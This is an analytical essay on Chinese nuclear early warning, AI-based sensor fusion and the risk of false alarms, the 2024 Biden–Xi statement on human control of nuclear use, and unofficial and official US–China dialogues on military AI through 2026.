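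Even with early-warning sensors, China could not launch most of its force on warning on an ordinary day if it stores the vast majority of its warheads away from their launchers, as Kristensen and Korda think. Launch on warning may cover only part of the force, perhaps some of the new silos, or China may intend to adopt it only in a crisis. In 2015, Zhao recommended limiting the posture to crises if China adopted it at all. This would make accidents less likely in peacetime, but China would be raising its alert level when a false alarm was most dangerous.

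Zhao also pointed out that China could respond to a warning by dispersing its mobile missiles or sending some of them deep underground, without launching any. A false alarm would waste some fuel and perhaps worry the Americans, but it would not start a nuclear war. This use of early warning fits Li's argument about safety much better than launch on warning does.

### Confirmation by two sensors

The United States guards against false alarms with a rule called dual phenomenology. Two different sources of information, usually an infrared satellite and a radar, must confirm an attack before the country launches a retaliatory strike. The rule matters because real attacks are so rare that even a very good sensor will produce far more false alarms than true ones.

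Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in any one period of watching is one in a million, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the periods without one. In a billion periods, the sensor would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about a million false alarms. The probability that a single alarm meant a real attack would therefore be only about 0.1%.

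If a second sensor of the same quality were added, and its errors were independent of the first's, both would detect about 980 of the 1,000 attacks, and both would give a false alarm at the same time in only about 1,000 of the billion periods. When both sensors gave an alarm, the probability of a real attack would be about 50%. But if a tenth of the false alarms occurred in both sensors, operators would see the same two alarms and the probability of a real attack would be only about 1%, because there would be about 100,000 double false alarms against the same 980 real attacks.

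Richter and Tom think that Chinese work on data fusion could weaken confirmation in this way. Fusion software, which often uses machine learning, combines measurements from many sensors into one assessment. If commanders see only that assessment, they may not know whether the satellite and the radar each detected a missile or one strong signal decided the result. A fault in the software can also corrupt the evidence from both sensors at once. In a similar case in the United States in 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false reports of a Soviet attack, but officers could check the sensors directly, and these had detected nothing.

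Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if a sensor fails, as Richter and Tom acknowledge. A well-designed system could also show the separate readings next to the combined one. But AI would have to reduce false alarms dramatically to make up for the sensors' lost independence. In the example, if a tenth of false alarms still fooled both sensors, cutting each sensor's false alarm rate tenfold would raise the probability of a real attack from 1% to only about 9%. Getting back to 50% would take a hundredfold cut.

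Richter and Tom's finding about China is uncertain. They write in their summary that China "likely lacks" the two-sensor safeguard, but in their conclusion that this is difficult to assess with high confidence. Their evidence is indirect. It includes technical papers on sensor fusion, one by researchers linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang, and official praise for a Rocket Force researcher who removed security measures that slowed command. They support their point about Chinese optimism over AI partly with the 2025 Jamestown article, which Richter also wrote. None of this describes the procedure that Chinese officers would follow in an attack. China has both kinds of sensor and could require them to agree without disclosing that requirement.

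Richter and Tom name some signs that would count against their view, such as commanders using fused results only as advice, or separate algorithms assessing the data from each type of sensor. They have found few such signs, but China would have good reason to keep such procedures secret.

They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about false negatives, or failures to detect something real, an emphasis American military analysts did not share. Requiring alarms from both sensors does make missed attacks more common, raising the share missed in the example from 1% to about 2%. This matters less for a state that can ride out an attack and retaliate later than for one that expects to lose nearly everything.

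The calculation also depends heavily on how likely leaders think an attack is before the alarm sounds. If they put the chance at one in a thousand instead of one in a million, a single alarm from one sensor raises it to about 50%. In a crisis, the higher estimate might be reasonable, or it might come from misreading the enemy, and leaders cannot tell which from better sensors or better AI.

### The Chinese debate over AI

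Some Chinese experts expect AI to make nuclear war less likely. Saalman describes a 2018 report for CISS, the Tsinghua centre, in which Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information when nuclear states distrust each other and cannot guess each other's intentions. In 2022, an academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Other experts cited in the Jamestown article expect AI to screen incoming data, separate real warnings from false ones and give leaders more time.

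The proposals go beyond early warning. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, translate a Chinese analysis that lists three ways to combine AI with nuclear weapons: analysing intelligence and supporting decisions, improving command and control, and building launchers that can act with more autonomy, which would put AI much closer to the use of the weapon.

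Other Chinese writers warn against going that far. One, writing in the *PLA Daily* in 2021, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to build automated retaliation systems. Analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology fear that fast, AI-enabled cyber attacks could increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, especially for a country that launches on warning. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at CISS, argued in 2024 that higher nuclear readiness among all the major powers would make false alarms more likely. He was criticising Biden's nuclear policy, but Richter and Tom think he was also indirectly criticising China's.

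These positions partly overlap, since someone can reject automated retaliation and still want AI to filter the data. Richter and Tom themselves think that China is unlikely to maintain an automated system. The disagreement is over how far to trust the filter. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) takes a middle position from outside China, arguing that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, but only if governments understand its risks better. The optimists have a good case for AI that sorts data and leaves the original readings available, but a much weaker one for AI that replaces those readings, because that removes the means of catching the AI's mistakes.

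Chinese experts also worry about American military AI. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, Ding and Jiang (2025) argue that AI in American armaments could encourage pre-emptive nuclear strikes and escalation in a crisis. They want China to promote international rules and look for areas of cooperation with the United States, but also to greatly strengthen its own AI-enabled forces. One would expect this combination from Li's account of technical lagging. But Shanahan notes that the mere perception that a state is putting AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising.

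## Human control of nuclear use and the unofficial US–China dialogues

The United States and China reached their main agreement on AI and nuclear weapons when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. It is a single sentence, which each government published in its own account of the meeting. It commits both countries to human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but does not extend that commitment to the warnings and analysis leaders would use to make the decision. Scholars and former officials from both countries have since proposed ways to extend the agreement.

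### The statement of November 2024

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), uses the same words but has "stressed" where the American text has "affirmed". The American account also includes agreements to address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety and develop military AI prudently. The Chinese account omits these, so the nuclear sentence is the only point about military AI that appears in both.

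Neither version of the sentence mentions AI, although both come in a passage about it. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, made the link explicit in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) by adding the words "instead of AI". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, also presented the sentence as a statement about AI in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons, but thought the two countries needed a basic principle to build on. He described the agreement as nuclear risk reduction, which aims to avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which concerns how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them.

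Two months earlier, a summit on military AI in Seoul had declared that humans should make the key decisions on nuclear use. China declined to sign, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). When a reporter asked what had changed, Sullivan said only that the two sides had not had an agreement a year before and now did. China may have objected to a different part of the Seoul text, not the statement on nuclear use.

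Searches in English and Chinese found no comment by Li on the Lima statement. Human control of the final decision would not prevent the false warnings that Li described in 2020, because a leader who believes a false alarm still makes a human decision. This follows from Li's earlier argument but is not evidence of Li's view of the statement.

### What the statement leaves open

The wording allows AI to supply the evidence and the options, and it also doesn't rule out a decision made in advance. A leader might switch on an automatic retaliation system, like the Soviet Dead Hand, at the start of a crisis. The leader could then claim that a person had made the decision, although no person would have assessed the attack that triggered the launch. Few governments would defend that reading in public, but a more precise rule would exclude it.

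Engineers usually distinguish three degrees of human control. A system with a human "in the loop" waits for a person's approval, one with a human "on the loop" acts unless a person stops it, and one with a human "out of the loop" acts without supervision. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua's CISS, applies these terms to nuclear weapons in a contribution to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Sun would allow either of the first two arrangements in nuclear command and control. Having a human "on the loop" might be reasonable for a system that routes messages, but for a launch order it would mean that the missiles launch unless somebody intervenes in time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 statement. Sun adds that the human role in both kinds of system is often little more than formal approval.

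Even if the two governments agreed on definitions, they would struggle to check compliance. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence who has led the American side in unofficial talks on AI, explains why in the same publication. The same AI software may run in civilian and military networks, and an outside observer can hardly tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not the software that analyses radar signals. Letting foreign inspectors examine the software could show them how to attack it.

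Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons, but have not formally committed to forgoing it. It also considers the obstacles to agreements on AI real but often overstated. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years even if AI changes within months. Much of the testing of commercial AI is already partly public, so negotiators can refer to it without exposing secret programmes. The public testing is a good argument for agreeing on test standards, but it helps less with nuclear command systems, where the most important procedures are secret.

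### Unofficial talks and Li's part in them

Scholars and former officials often work on such problems in Track II dialogues, in which they do not speak for their governments. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in one, writes in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials rarely have time to discuss one subject for a hundred hours, while outsiders do. Outsiders can also test an idea that a government would not yet want to propose, because the government can deny any connection with it. Because the talks are unofficial, the participants cannot commit their governments to anything, and officials may ignore the results.

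Li has taken part in this kind of dialogue. One produced the 2021 paper on cyber threats to nuclear command systems, but because the paper is a joint text, it does not show what Li argued in the discussions or where Li disagreed. Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, has a short profile of Li on its website, but the profile does not mention any meeting Li attended or any argument Li made there.

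The best-known dialogue on military AI is the one CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held since October 2019. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), participants trace it to a session on AI at a conference in Beijing in July 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped start it on the American side, feared that each country would expand its military AI because the other was doing so. He also thought that useful nuclear norms had often begun between two states and then spread. The dialogue had met 11 times by January 2025 and 14 times by June 2026.

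Li's participation in these meetings can be neither confirmed nor ruled out, because no full list of participants appears to be public. Li has a link with CISS, but was not on the panel at the January 2025 event and did not contribute to the report on AI that CISS published in June 2026.

The dialogue's members found early on that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms, so each team wrote its own parallel glossary, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* describes. The two glossaries help readers see what each side means by a word, but do not bind the sides to a single meaning.

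Kahl says that the participants had already found common ground on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that Biden and Xi then endorsed this principle. The timing is consistent with the dialogue having led to the agreement, but does not prove that it did. The two governments had also held their own talks on AI in May 2024, and Sullivan did not explain how the agreement came about. The dialogue may have mattered most by showing officials that the other side would accept such a statement.

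Participants disagree over how much trust such talks require. Edelman says mutual interest keeps the Brookings–CISS dialogue going and that the governments do not trust each other. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, argues in her contribution to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that rebuilding basic trust is the only way forward. Her position is close to the Chinese officials' message that political relations should improve before nuclear talks begin. But she proposes starting with technical discussions of risk, which could go ahead while relations remain poor.

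### Proposals for going further

Kahl wants to add to the 2024 statement a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other country's nuclear command, control and communications. Baptista and Chen (2026) report in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, argues instead that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyber attacks on those systems or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposes red lines barring AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy.

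Suppose an American officer orders an AI tool to shut down a Chinese communications system that carries nuclear orders. Kahl's pledge would forbid the attack, but Sisson's rule would permit it because a human initiated it. Whether Jiang's red line would forbid it depends on how much the tool did without further instructions. If the officer used malware without AI, none of the three rules would apply, although the danger to China would be the same.

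One weakness of rules against using AI to attack nuclear command systems is that an operator who loses contact with missile units may not know for hours whether the cause was an attack, let alone whether the attacker used AI. A rule against disrupting these systems by any means would remove the need to establish whether AI was used. The joint statement on such attacks that Li, Acton and Zhao suggested in 2018 could take that form.

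A broader rule, however, would require more restraint from governments. Some command systems also serve conventional forces, and an army at war may be unwilling to spare them. A state that hopes to limit the damage of a nuclear war by striking first also has a reason to disable its rival's communications. Kahl's pledge rules out only one means of attack, so governments might accept it more readily, but it would protect them less.

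Sun is mainly concerned with the AI that each country puts into its own nuclear systems. In a chapter of Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic and says both countries should consider its possible benefits. Sun would divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, assess the risk at each, and look for red lines that both sides could accept. This would let negotiators permit AI that sorts satellite images while prohibiting AI that sends a launch order. Sun also suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the 2024 principle and extending it to other strategic weapons.

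Kahl's and Sun's positions are close, since a country could use AI in its own warning system and promise not to use it against its rival's. Sun differs more from Li on entanglement. Li and his co-authors had kept separating nuclear from conventional systems as a possible later step, but Sun considers it often infeasible and perhaps counterproductive. Sun would rather improve real-time assessment of whether a system's activation has a nuclear purpose, partly by fusing data from different sources. As in early warning, fusion could hide a disagreement between the sources.

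Governments would also have to decide which dangers to tackle first. Sisson considers the usual method of multiplying an event's probability by the seriousness of its effects, but points out that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. For example, if a hypothetical drone swarm accident would kill 1,000 people and has a 1% to 10% chance of happening, the expected number of deaths is between 10 and 100. If a nuclear accident would kill ten million people and its chance is between one in a billion and one in a thousand, the expected number is between 0.01 and 10,000, so either danger could rank first.

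Sisson's alternatives are to count the foreseeable ways a system could cause a crisis, or to start with the technologies closest to military use. Sun prefers to prioritize technologies near deployment while watching for immature ones that advance suddenly. Sun's approach is practical, but it could give low priority to a rare and catastrophic failure in an old command system.

### Doubts about hotlines

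Jiang also proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity in a network, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. The first country could use the hotline to explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

Baptista and Chen contrast this with the doubts of Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University about the existing military crisis line. Chinese officials did not answer American calls after a Chinese balloon flew over the United States in February 2023. Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. A line this slow could not stop a launch on warning, which has to happen within minutes. It might still help after a slower incident, such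 as a cyber intrusion that damaged a command network without producing an attack warning.

An explanation over a hotline is also hard to believe, because a government that had attacked deliberately could claim it was an accident. Suppose American leaders think an incident is equally likely to have been deliberate or accidental. They expect China to call promptly 90% of the time after an accident and 50% of the time after a deliberate attack, to deceive them. A call would lower their estimate of the probability of a deliberate attack only from 50% to about 36%, while silence would raise it to about 83%. If Chinese officials actually stay silent for days after accidents too, the Americans would be badly mistaken to treat silence as strong evidence of a deliberate attack.

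Regular use in peacetime would reduce this problem, because each side would learn how quickly the other answers and how often its explanations prove true. Kahl also proposes that the two countries guard against forged calls by promising not to use AI to imitate official communications and by agreeing on ways to verify a voice or a text.

### Official talks from 2024 to 2026

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, calls them "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they could achieve. Xiao wrote in *Foreign Policy* in September 2026 that the two countries held no more formal talks on the subject for two years, during which AI advanced quickly.

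In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a new government dialogue on AI. On 21 September, days before Xi's visit to Washington, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides had discussed AI during trade consultations. These talks were the first on AI since Trump returned to office, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described them as the first AI dialogue between the two countries.

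The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The two governments did announce a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (both announcements are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it the AI dialogue. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term. This difference in wording probably has little practical effect, but a similar difference over "human control" could matter a great deal.

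The sentences that set up the dialogue and the channel do not mention nuclear weapons. On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent was speaking about AI in general. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

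The two governments also organise their work on AI differently. Baptista and Chen report that China has made AI a formal responsibility of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons. The United States divides it among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, and the treasury secretary presented the plans for the new dialogue. If the talks focus on trade and commercial AI, the officials who know most about nuclear command may have little part in them. Neither government had publicly endorsed Sisson and Jiang's proposals when Baptista and Chen wrote in September 2026.
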